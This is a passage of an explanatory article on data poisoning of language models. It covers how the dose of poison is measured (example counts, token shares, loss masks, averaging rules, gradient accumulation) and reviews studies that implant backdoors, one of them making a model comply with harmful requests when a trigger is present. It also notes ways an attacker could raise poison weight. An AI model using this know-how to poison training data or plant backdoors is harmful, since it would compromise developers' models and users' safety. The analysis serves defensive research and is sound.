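# How example count, token share and token position set the dose in data poisoning and fine-tuning

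## What does "dose" mean when a model is trained on bad examples?

In data poisoning, an attacker writes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, and the model learns a behavior that its developers did not want. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term only when an adversary controls part of the training data. Bad examples also enter datasets by accident, and their author's intent does not affect how exposure is counted.

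The dose is the amount of training exposure to the unwanted behavior. It has no agreed unit. Some researchers count poisoned documents, some report the percentage of documents that are poisoned, and others report the percentage of the text that is poisoned. The two percentages can differ by a factor of a hundred or more for the same dataset, and it is an open question which of the three measures best predicts what the model will do.

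### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-token reply is about 225 words.

A language model is trained to predict the next token. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.7 when that probability was one half and 4.6 when it was one in a hundred. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that lowers the loss. Each adjustment is called a gradient step and uses a batch of examples at once. A full pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

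Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining uses a vast amount of general text, much of it from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that efficiently training a model with 520 billion weights takes 11 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the developers want. Both stages use next-token prediction, but they usually differ in which tokens the model is trained to predict.

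In pretraining, all the text normally counts. In fine-tuning, developers want the model to learn to answer prompts, and they have little interest in teaching it to write them. They therefore apply a loss mask, a setting that gives each token a weight of one or zero. For a single example the loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | all earlier tokens),

where yₜ is the token at place t and mₜ is its mask value. With completion-only loss, mₜ is zero throughout the prompt and one throughout the response. With full-token loss it is one in both. The documentation of a common training tool, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, gives completion-only loss as the default for data that comes in prompt-and-response pairs, and a single setting switches it off. A masked prompt still matters, because the model takes it into account when it predicts the response. It just adds no loss of its own.

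Developers also choose which weights to change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hugging Face advises a higher learning rate for LoRA, so a LoRA run and a full run on identical data tend to differ in both the weights trained and the learning rate, and counting examples or tokens doesn't capture either difference.

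### Poisoned examples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned example is a training document, or a prompt with its response, that an attacker has written or altered. Much of it may be ordinary text. The target tokens are the ones that show the behavior the attacker wants the model to learn, and in a long response they may be a single word.

Many attackers aim for a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small case in which a model learns to name a country's capital correctly even if the user suggests the wrong city. In the poisoned examples, a short fixed phrase (the trigger) precedes the question, and the response agrees with the user's mistake. The name of the wrong city supplies the target tokens.

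An attacker can poison a model without a trigger phrase by tying the behavior to a whole kind of task, such as writing poems, so that any request for a poem sets it off. Other poison has no visible target. In one design from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German writes lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model on those lists to see whether it starts to answer in German. The lists contain no German words and no identifiable target tokens, so a dose measured in target tokens would be zero.

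Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs meant to elicit the implanted behavior that succeed. They collect outputs on prompts that were not in the training data and check each one for the behavior by searching for a word, running a language classifier or asking another model to judge. Outputs vary between runs, so it helps to generate several. Researchers also need to compare the results with those of an unpoisoned model, since it may occasionally show the same behavior.

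A high ASR could also come from a model that misbehaves on everything, so researchers report clean accuracy, which they measure on inputs without the trigger. Khilar points out that an attack that greatly lowers clean accuracy is of little use, because the model's owner would notice. Khilar defines clean accuracy as the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) study a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, and they define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch. A model could score perfectly on that measure and still have become worse at answering questions. Souly, Rando and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves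 normally, to find out how precisely it has learned the trigger.

### Counting the dose in one small dataset

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, and the poisoned examples contain about 3,000 of the 171,000 tokens. These sizes come from *PoisonForge*, a benchmark by Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026). Suppose also that each poisoned response mentions the attacker's chosen word once, and that the word is two tokens long.

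The simplest measure of dose is the number of poisoned examples, here 10. Training for six epochs repeats each example six times, for 60 exposures in total. Counting exposures assumes that ten examples repeated six times have the same effect as sixty different examples used once each. That is a substantial assumption, because a model may memorize the wording of a repeated example without learning anything more general from it.

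The example poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples, which here is 10 out of 1,010, or about 1%. The token poison rate is the same ratio counted in tokens, which here is 1.8%. It is higher because the poisoned examples average 300 tokens each and the clean ones average 168. An attacker could bring the token rate below the example rate by writing 10 poisoned examples that are shorter than the average clean one.

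Most of those 3,000 tokens are harmless, though. The target share of the loss includes only the tokens that carry the behavior, and here there are 20. If every token in the dataset has equal weight, their share is 20 out of 171,000, or roughly 0.01%. A loss mask changes this figure. For example, if the prompts accounted for 71,000 tokens, completion-only loss would leave 100,000 in the denominator and raise the share to 0.02%. The way the program averages the loss over a batch can also change the share. The share measures only weight, and a word to which the model assigns a very low probability produces a larger loss than its neighbors do at the same weight.

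Dose could also mean the number of gradient steps that contain poison, which Souly and colleagues suggest may influence whether a model learns a backdoor. With batches of 32 examples, one epoch takes 32 steps, and random shuffling spreads the ten poisoned examples over about nine of them, or more than a quarter of the steps. If the developer put all ten into one batch, only one step would contain poison, but the count and the poison rates would not change.

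Response position is where the target tokens fall within the response, as a fraction of its length. In a response of 250 tokens, a word that begins at the 25th token sits at 0.1 and one that begins at the 225th sits at 0.9. Unlike the other measures, response position describes the location of the exposure rather than its amount, so moving the word from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the other measures unchanged. For long documents, a related measure is the offset, the distance in tokens from the start of the context window (the text the model can process at one time).

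The table gives the remaining units for this dataset and two altered versions. In one, the developer uses ten times as many clean examples of the same average length. In the other, the attacker uses the chosen word five times in each poisoned response without making the response longer.

| Unit of dose | Original dataset | 10,000 clean examples | Five mentions per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 10 | 10 | 10 |
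| Exposures over six epochs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Example poison rate | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Token poison rate | 1.8% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Target share of the loss, all tokens weighted equally | 0.012% | 0.0012% | 0.058% |
| Steps with poison per epoch, batches of 32 | about 9 of 32 | about 10 of 313 | about 9 of 32 |

If the attacker had added ten more poisoned examples of the same kind, every figure in the original column would have gone up. An experiment that varies only the number of poisoned examples therefore shows that more poison has more effect, but not which unit of dose is responsible. To separate the units, researchers have to change one while holding others fixed. Adding clean data lowers the rates without changing the count, and adding mentions raises the target share without changing the count or the rates.

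### What "strength" can mean

The effect of a dose also needs a definition. Poisoning studies measure at least three different things and call them all "strength".

One outcome is whether the model learns the behavior at all, and researchers have to choose a threshold for that. In their experiments with a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They compare outputs with and without the trigger and count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The smallest dose that succeeds depends on the threshold chosen.

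Another is how often the behavior appears once the model has learned it, which is what ASR measures. A mean ASR of 40% over ten versions of an attack might come from ten versions that each work 40% of the time, or from four that always work and six that never do, and these cases have quite different implications for a defender. ASR also depends on when it is measured. Clarke and colleagues generally report the rate at the end of training but sometimes report the peak of each run, which makes a behavior that comes and goes during training look stronger.

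Strength can also mean persistence. A model poisoned in pretraining usually goes through much more training before anyone uses it, including safety fine-tuning. To study persistence, researchers continue training on clean data and retest the model at intervals. Souly and colleagues do so for at least 1,700 further steps in one set of experiments. A dose large enough to install a behavior could well be too small to make it last, and the unit that best predicts whether the behavior is installed may not predict whether it lasts.

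### Why the unit matters for risk

Estimates of how much data an attacker must poison depend heavily on the unit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that earlier work assumed an attacker would need to poison a certain percentage of the data. Suppose the necessary share were 0.1% of tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Poisoning a model with 600 million weights, trained on 12 billion tokens, would then take about 7,000 documents. For a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, it would take about 155,000. On this assumption, the size of their training data protects large models. If a fixed number of documents is enough, that protection disappears, and a bigger corpus just makes the poisoned documents easier to hide.

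The unit also affects which published results a risk analyst can compare. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) expresses the dose as a fraction of pretraining tokens and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting clean text. It does not measure whether a backdoor succeeds, so its percentages can't be used directly to estimate how many documents an attacker would need to plant one.

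Someone who inspects the 1,010 examples before training and finds all the poison could truthfully report that 1%, 1.8% or 0.01% of the data is bad. Under a rule that accepts any dataset below 0.1%, this one would fail on the first two figures and pass on the third. The inspector can calculate the example and token rates from the file alone, but exposures, the target share of the loss and the number of steps with poison depend on the epochs, mask and batch size, which the developer chooses later. Two companies that train on the same public dataset can therefore give their models quite different doses of the same poison.

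## How does the training loss weigh one token against another?

Part of the difference comes from how each company averages the loss. The formula in the previous section covers a single example, but a gradient step uses a batch, so the training program has to combine the losses of all the batch's tokens into one number. There are two common ways to do this, and the same target token can weigh more than four times as much under one as under the other.

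### Two ways to average

Suppose a batch contains B sequences, and let ℓᵢₜ and mᵢₜ be the loss and mask value of token t in sequence i. Sequence i then has nᵢ = Σₜ mᵢₜ counted tokens, and the batch has N = Σᵢ nᵢ.

Token-mean loss adds up all the counted losses and divides once:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ ℓᵢₜ.

Sequence-mean loss takes an average within each sequence and then averages across sequences:

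L = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ mᵢₜ ℓᵢₜ.

A token's weight is the factor that multiplies its loss ℓ in the batch loss. Under token-mean loss, every counted token has weight 1/N, where N is the number of counted tokens in the batch. Under sequence-mean loss, the weight is 1/(B·nᵢ), where B is the number of sequences in the batch and nᵢ is the number of counted tokens in the token's own sequence, so the lengths of the other sequences don't affect it. The weights in a batch add up to one in both cases, so k target tokens in one sequence have a share of k/N under token-mean loss and k/(B·nᵢ) under sequence-mean loss.

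A batch of 32 sequences might contain 31 clean ones with 200 counted tokens each and one poisoned response with 100, one of which is the target. The batch then has 6,300 counted tokens, so the target's weight is 1/6,300 under token-mean loss and 1/3,200 under sequence-mean loss. If the attacker pads the response with ordinary text to 1,000 tokens, the weight falls by 12.5% to 1/7,200 under token-mean loss, and tenfold to 1/32,000 under sequence-mean loss. How much a long response dilutes the poison therefore depends on the averaging rule as well as on length.

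Sequence-mean loss and token-mean loss give the target equal weight when the poisoned response has 200 tokens, the same as its neighbors. Sequence-mean loss gives the target more weight if the response is shorter, and token-mean loss does if it is longer.

The length of the clean responses also affects the target's weight under token-mean loss, but not under sequence-mean loss. If the 31 clean responses were 2,000 tokens long instead of 200, the weight of the target in the 100-token response would fall to 1/62,100 under token-mean loss but stay at 1/3,200 under sequence-mean loss. An attacker who knows that a developer uses sequence-mean loss can therefore raise the target's weight just by writing short responses, regardless of the rest of the data.

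Padding dilutes a target of fixed size, but in a backdoor that switches the model's output to German, like the one in the previous section, nearly the whole response is the target, so a longer response contains more target tokens. Under sequence-mean loss, the target's share of the loss is 1/32, or about 3%, at any length. Under token-mean loss, that share rises from 1.6% at 100 tokens to 14% at 1,000, so a longer response makes this kind of poison stronger, at least by weight in the loss.

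The loss mask affects a token's weight by changing n and N. If every prompt in the batch had 200 tokens, full-token loss would reduce the target's weight in the 100-token response from 1/6,300 to 1/12,700 under token-mean loss, and from 1/3,200 to 1/9,600 under sequence-mean loss. Over a whole epoch of equal-sized batches, the batch size cancels out. In the dataset of 1,010 examples from the previous section, the 20 target tokens had 0.012% of the weight when all tokens counted equally. With sequence-mean loss they would have about 0.007%, because the poisoned examples are longer than average. Experiments that vary response length and the mask could test whether ASR follows these weights.

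### How a trainer can change the rule

Many developers accept the default rule of their training software, and other settings can then change it without any warning.

One such setting is packing, which joins several short examples into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes it as a single switch. If the program then averages "per sequence", it averages over each pack instead of each example. Suppose one pack holds the 1,000-token poisoned response and 13 clean ones, and another holds the remaining 18 clean ones. Each pack has 3,600 counted tokens, so the target's weight is 1/(2 × 3,600), or 1/7,200. This is the same weight as under token-mean loss, and more than four times the weight under sequence-mean loss without packing. To avoid this, the program has to track where each example begins and ends.

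Truncation cuts off sequences that exceed a maximum length. If the program keeps only the first 500 tokens of the poisoned response, a target at token 900 has zero weight. A target at token 100 remains, and under sequence-mean loss its weight doubles to 1/16,000. The prompt also counts toward the maximum length, so a long prompt can push the target past the cut. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher method that trims every sequence to the length of the shortest one in its batch, so whether a token contributes to the loss depends on which other examples are in the batch.

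The most common problem arises with gradient accumulation, which is used when a batch may not fit in one processor's memory, such as a batch of 32 long sequences. The program splits the batch into G micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once at the end. This should give the same result as processing the batch whole, but it doesn't if the program averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages the G results. Each token in a micro-batch with n counted tokens then has a weight of 1/(G·n) instead of 1/N, where N is the number of counted tokens in the whole batch.

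When each micro-batch is a single sequence, averaging the loss within each micro-batch and then across micro-batches gives the sequence-mean formula. If a developer chooses token-mean loss but sets the micro-batch size to one to save memory, the target in the 1,000-token response gets a weight of 1/32,000 instead of 1/7,200. With eight micro-batches of four sequences each, the weight is 1/12,800.

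Small batches on several processors have the same effect. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization*, part of the documentation for a training tool, gives the example of two processors, one with 900 valid tokens and the other with 100. If each processor averages the loss over its own tokens and the program then averages the two gradients, a token on the second processor has nine times the weight of one on the first.

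### The gradient-accumulation error of 2024

Widely used training software made this mistake for years. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) credits one developer with finding it in 2021 and another with rediscovering it in October 2024. The Hans, who build the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, reproduced the error by training with an effective batch size of 16 in several ways, from 16 sequences at once to one sequence at a time over 16 accumulation steps. The runs should have matched, but the reported loss was always higher with more accumulation steps.

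Dividing by token count caused the gap between the loss curves, which lined up when the Hans removed the division altogether. Rounding error in the additions had been a popular explanation, but using higher-precision numbers made no difference. The Hans' fix counts the tokens in all the micro-batches beforehand and divides by that total.

Their proof that the faulty method gives a higher loss when lengths differ assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, so short sequences have more loss per token. The faulty method gives those sequences extra weight, which raises the average. If the long sequences had more loss per token, the reported loss would be too low instead. The error disappears when all sequences have the same number of counted tokens, as they often do in pretraining.

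The Hans also measured its effect on the trained weights. The distance between the LoRA weights of an accumulated run and those of a full-batch run grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased, and the fix reduced the discrepancy more than tenfold. They did not test whether the models behaved differently. Still, a poisoning experiment that used gradient accumulation before the fix may have averaged the loss differently from the way its code appears to specify.

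Hugging Face's trainers received the fix within days. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the current trainer can divide the summed loss by the number of prediction targets across all micro-batches, which gives the token-mean loss over the full batch. A custom loss function has to accept this count as an input and divide by it. Otherwise the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps, and the old problem can return. Fireworks AI, which offers training as a cloud service, lets users divide by the number of tokens or sequences and uses tokens by default.

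The token count can also be wrong. *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, a May 2026 change to Hugging Face's library, corrected a count that could include the first token of each sequence, which has no earlier token to predict it from. In a batch of 32 sequences, this error adds at most 32 to the divisor, which shrinks every token's weight by the same small factor without changing their relative weights.

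Even a correct token-mean loss gives tokens equal weight only within a step, because the token count N changes from batch to batch. Song and colleagues measured the effect of this in a small model, with 87 million weights, that predicts tokens of recorded speech. Grouping sequences of similar length into the same batches during the first epoch lowered perplexity from 31.86 to 31.68. It also raised the standard deviation of the batches' token counts from 4% of the mean to 31%, and gave tokens in the shortest sequences, on average, about 2.9 times the weight of tokens in the longest. When the researchers instead divided each batch's summed loss by the same fixed number, the benefit of grouping disappeared (perplexity was 31.86 without grouping and 31.88 with it). The apparent benefit of data order therefore came at least partly from the weighting. The difference was small and the data contained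 no poison, but a study of how to schedule poisoned batches could also mistake an effect of weighting for an effect of order.

### From weight to gradient

A token's weight sets how much its loss counts. How much the token changes the model also depends on how well the model already predicts it.

The model gives each possible next token a score z, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If y is the correct token, its loss is

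ℓ = −z_y + log Σₐ exp(zₐ).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p_y − 1, and for any other token's score it is that token's probability, pₐ. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes this as the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. A gradient step moves against the derivative, so it raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

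The push on the correct token's score is 0.99 when the model gave that token a probability of 0.01, 0.5 when the probability was 0.5, and 0.01 when it was 0.99. Tokens the model already predicts well therefore contribute little, even at full weight. The push never exceeds one, although the loss has no upper limit.

If the two tokens of the attacker's word in a 1,000-token poisoned response each have a probability of 0.01, and the other 998 tokens each have 0.99, the two tokens have 0.2% of the response's loss weight but supply about a sixth of the total push (1.98, against 9.98 for the rest). Most tokens in real text are less predictable than those 998, so the true fraction would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.2%.

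Target tokens can be predictable too. Once the model has seen the first token of an unusual word, the second may be almost certain, so nearly all the push comes from the first. Tokens late in a response often become easier to predict because the model has more text to predict from. Later exposures also deliver smaller doses as the model learns the target. By the time it gives the target a probability of 0.9, another exposure pushes only about a tenth as hard as the earliest ones did.

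So far this section has described the gradient at the model's output. To update the weights, training carries that gradient back through the network, where the effects of different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own responses and a reward determines which to encourage. Training on a random 20% of response tokens gave an average accuracy of 42.60 on reasoning tests, against 43.55 with all the tokens. When they instead trained only on the 20% of tokens for which the model drew most diffusely on the earlier text, five of eight runs collapsed. They found that these tokens produced large gradients in unstable directions.

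Training on a random fifth of the tokens works when what the model should learn is spread across the whole response, as reasoning is. But if the target is only two tokens, a random fifth would miss both about 64% of the time.

### What the optimizer cancels

Errors in averaging often make every gradient too large or too small by the same factor. With plain gradient descent this changes the size of each step. Most developers of language models use an adaptive optimizer such as Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight in the model: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from some corrections, the change to the weight is

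Δ = −η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient in the run is ten times larger, m is ten times larger and so is √v, and the factor cancels.

A developer who posts as mmathew23 found an error of this kind in the training of some models that handle both images and text. The software divided the loss twice by the number of accumulation steps. With eight steps, every gradient would be one-eighth of its correct size, but an adaptive optimizer would compensate almost completely, and the target's share of the loss would not change.

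The optimizer doesn't cancel a change in the tokens' relative shares of the loss. Suppose the clean tokens in a batch pull one parameter up with a force of 6 and the poisoned tokens pull it down with a force of 9, for a net pull of 3 downward. Multiplying everything by ten makes the net pull 30 downward, and the optimizer takes the same step. Cutting only the poisoned tokens' weight by a factor of ten leaves a net pull of 5.1 upward, so the parameter moves the other way. Rescaling the total afterward can't undo that, because the optimizer receives only the sum.

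The cancellation works only if the factor stays constant over many steps, because m and v are averages over time. Gradient clipping, which many developers use, can also make it incomplete. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit. If an error inflates all the gradients, more of them exceed the limit, and steps that would have been unusually large end up the same size as the others.

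Adam rescales the update to each parameter separately, so it could cancel a change in the poison's share for a parameter that only poisoned examples move. This exception is probably minor, because clean text moves nearly all the parameters in a language model. The rescaling also means that halving a token's loss weight need not halve its effect. Song and colleagues caution that ratios of loss coefficients are not ratios of AdamW updates.

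### Averaging rules in current recipes

Developers choose averaging rules to improve ordinary performance, and their arguments are mostly about long responses. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) aims to teach models to write at length, and it uses token-mean loss because each token of a long output would otherwise count for less. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, moves away from sequence-mean loss for the same reason, and also because some very long responses consist of gibberish or repetition and sequence-mean loss gives their tokens too little weight to discourage them effectively. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer either briefly or at length, and it uses token-mean loss so that the long answers, which handle the hardest problems, don't receive weaker gradients per token.

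*EviRover* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for AI agents, whose records of a task vary enormously in length. Under token-mean loss, a few very long records can dominate the update. The effective number of sequences, usually one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the loss weight, measures this concentration. In the 32-sequence example with the 1,000-token response, it is 32 under sequence-mean loss and about 23 under token-mean loss. The disagreement is largely about what the long sequences contain. Equal weight per token makes sense if their tokens carry useful lessons, but it wastes the batch if much of their length is incidental.

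NVIDIA used both rules to train one model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single stage of supervised fine-tuning made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, so NVIDIA split the training into two stages. The first uses token-mean loss over the whole batch, to build strong reasoning from long responses. The second averages the loss within each conversation and then across conversations, so that long outputs no longer dominate. NVIDIA found that this restored performance on the short-output tasks while keeping the reasoning. However, the second stage also used longer packed sequences, a smaller batch and additional long-context data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

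The switch could matter a great deal to an attacker. If the average conversation in a batch has 10,000 output tokens and a poisoned one has 100, each token of the poisoned response would have 100 times as much weight in the second stage as in the first. NVIDIA's second stage also includes an auxiliary loss for predicting several tokens ahead, which still averages per token.

Other developers use a compromise. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) weight each token by one over the square root of the number of counted tokens in its example, then divide by the sum of these weights. They do this in both pretraining and fine-tuning of their image-and-text models, to avoid a bias toward long or short responses. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni*, Bie, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same relative weights for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, so only the hidden ones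 count. Their examples differ in length by up to a factor of 100. They report that averaging over tokens lets long sequences dominate the gradients, while averaging over examples encourages brevity. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a similar change from a per-sample loss to a "square-root-normalized per-token loss", made to balance text against multimodal data.

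Under all three rules, a token's weight is proportional to n⁻ᵃ, where n is the number of counted tokens in its sequence. The exponent a is 0 for token-mean loss, 1 for sequence-mean loss and ½ for the square-root rule. The table shows the weight of the single target token in the 32-sequence batch, with one row for the accumulation error.

| Averaging rule | 100-token response | 1,000-token response | Change |
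|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean | 1/6,300 | 1/7,200 | −12.5% |
| Eight micro-batches of four, averaged separately | 1/5,600 | 1/12,800 | −56% |
| Square-root | about 1/4,480 | about 1/14,900 | −70% |
| Sequence-mean | 1/3,200 | 1/32,000 | −90% |

Some recent methods weight tokens by what they contain or how likely they are. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts tokens into groups such as answers, citations and prose, and balances the loss between the groups, because a few tokens may contain most of the knowledge. If three groups each received a third of the weight, a target in a group of 100 tokens would weigh 1/300, more than 20 times its token-mean weight in the example.

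Giving more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability could hinder an attacker. *PriFT* (2026) describes several methods that do this, partly to reduce harmful updates. If the weight equaled the token's probability, the size of the gradient on the logit of a token at 0.01 would be about 0.01 instead of 0.99. An attacker's target often starts out with a low probability, so the model would learn it more slowly until that probability rose.

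## Is the number of poisoned examples what counts?

Most poisoning experiments vary the data rather than the loss, by changing how many poisoned examples the model sees or how much clean data comes with them. The largest such study found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Fine-tuning experiments mostly show the same pattern, although the number needed ranges from about 15 to more than 750. None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of the amount of text in them.

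### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. This gave 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count. With three random seeds for each, they trained 72 models.

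Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This is the gibberish backdoor described earlier, with its threshold of a 50-point increase in perplexity. At every model size, 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 points, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the same number of documents worked even though their share of the tokens differed by a factor of about 22.

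The timing of the backdoor's appearance is also consistent with the number of poisoned documents being what matters. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the backdoor's progress during training. With 500 poisoned documents, the effect began to rise after 20% to 25% of training, when the models had seen 100 to 125 of them. With 250, it began to rise after 45% to 75% of training, when the models had seen about 110 to 190.

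The smallest model was the slowest to learn from 250 documents, and its perplexity increase ended at about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents the gap disappeared, and all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Doubling the number of documents did not strengthen the final effect for the two largest models.

The constant number of poisoned documents is harder to interpret because model size and clean data grew together in the main comparison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset dilution by the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data vary clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. In all three versions of the 600-million-weight model, the effect rose after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents. The evidence that clean data alone makes little difference in pretraining from scratch therefore covers only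 a fourfold range, because model size also grew across the 20-fold range.

### Does it matter how the poison is spread over batches?

To test other factors with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They implanted the English-to-German backdoor using poisoned sequences of 2,048 tokens, each with the trigger at a random position and a German translation replacing the next 300 tokens.

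Each batch contained 1,024 sequences. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. When the share of poisoned sequences in those batches was fixed, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen, regardless of how far apart the poisoned batches were. The same was broadly true across overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%.

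The model needed more poisoned sequences to reach a given attack success rate when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. The denser batches contained five times as much poison (512 sequences instead of about 102) but only slightly reduced the number of steps needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but leave this hypothesis to future work.

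A plausible explanation is that the gradients in a batch all come from the same weights, so the 512th poisoned sequence pushes in much the same direction as the first. For weights where the clean gradients largely cancel out, the poison sets the direction of the update at either density, and an adaptive optimizer takes a step of similar size. Spreading the same sequences over more steps updates the model several times, with a new gradient each time.

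If this is right, the number of documents may have predicted success in pretraining because it was nearly the same as the number of training steps that included poison. At Pythia's batch size, the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens would take about 5,700 steps, and 250 randomly placed documents would fall in about 245 different steps. With the largest model's 260 billion tokens, almost every document would fall in a different step. The two counts differ substantially only when many poisoned sequences share a batch, which Souly and colleagues do not expect in realistic attacks on pretraining. Poisoned sequences can easily share a batch in fine-tuning, where datasets are small.

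An appendix reports a more direct test of the effect of prior clean training. The researchers took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained all three at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last checkpoint had already seen about four times as much clean data as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

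The way the poison was spread also affected persistence. Three mixtures of density and spacing each brought ASR to nearly 100% by the end of poisoning, but it then declined at different speeds during further training on clean data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Three mixtures are too few to show what makes a backdoor last.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

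For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used a more dangerous backdoor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. At every size, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The researchers also fitted an equation to these results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, it gives

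ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by only three or four. The exact form of the equation is tentative, because the search that produced it could have returned a different one given slightly different data, as the researchers acknowledge.

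They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the German backdoor, ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, but OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training method to explain why.

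In the experiments on harmful requests, every poisoned example was paired with a clean one in which the model refuses a harmful request that has no trigger. Runs with more poison therefore also had more refusals, which could weaken the backdoor or sharpen it. The clean data that grew a hundredfold was ordinary, harmless instructions, which do little to contradict the backdoor. The result therefore applies to dilution by unrelated data, and a developer who added thousands of refusals might get a different result.

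The learning rate mattered much more than dilution. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of German examples needed for an 80% ASR from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore constant only for a particular training recipe.

The order of the examples also mattered, and random mixing worked best for the attacker. Poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning was mostly ineffective by the end, because later clean training wore the backdoor away. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. It failed if the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last steps then barely changed the model.

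Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even at a constant learning rate. With less clean fine-tuning beforehand (1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000), an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples. This effect of order remains unexplained, but Souly and colleagues suspect that clean fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, a fourfold increase in earlier pretraining did not make the backdoor harder to learn.

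### A backdoor that needs at least 750 examples

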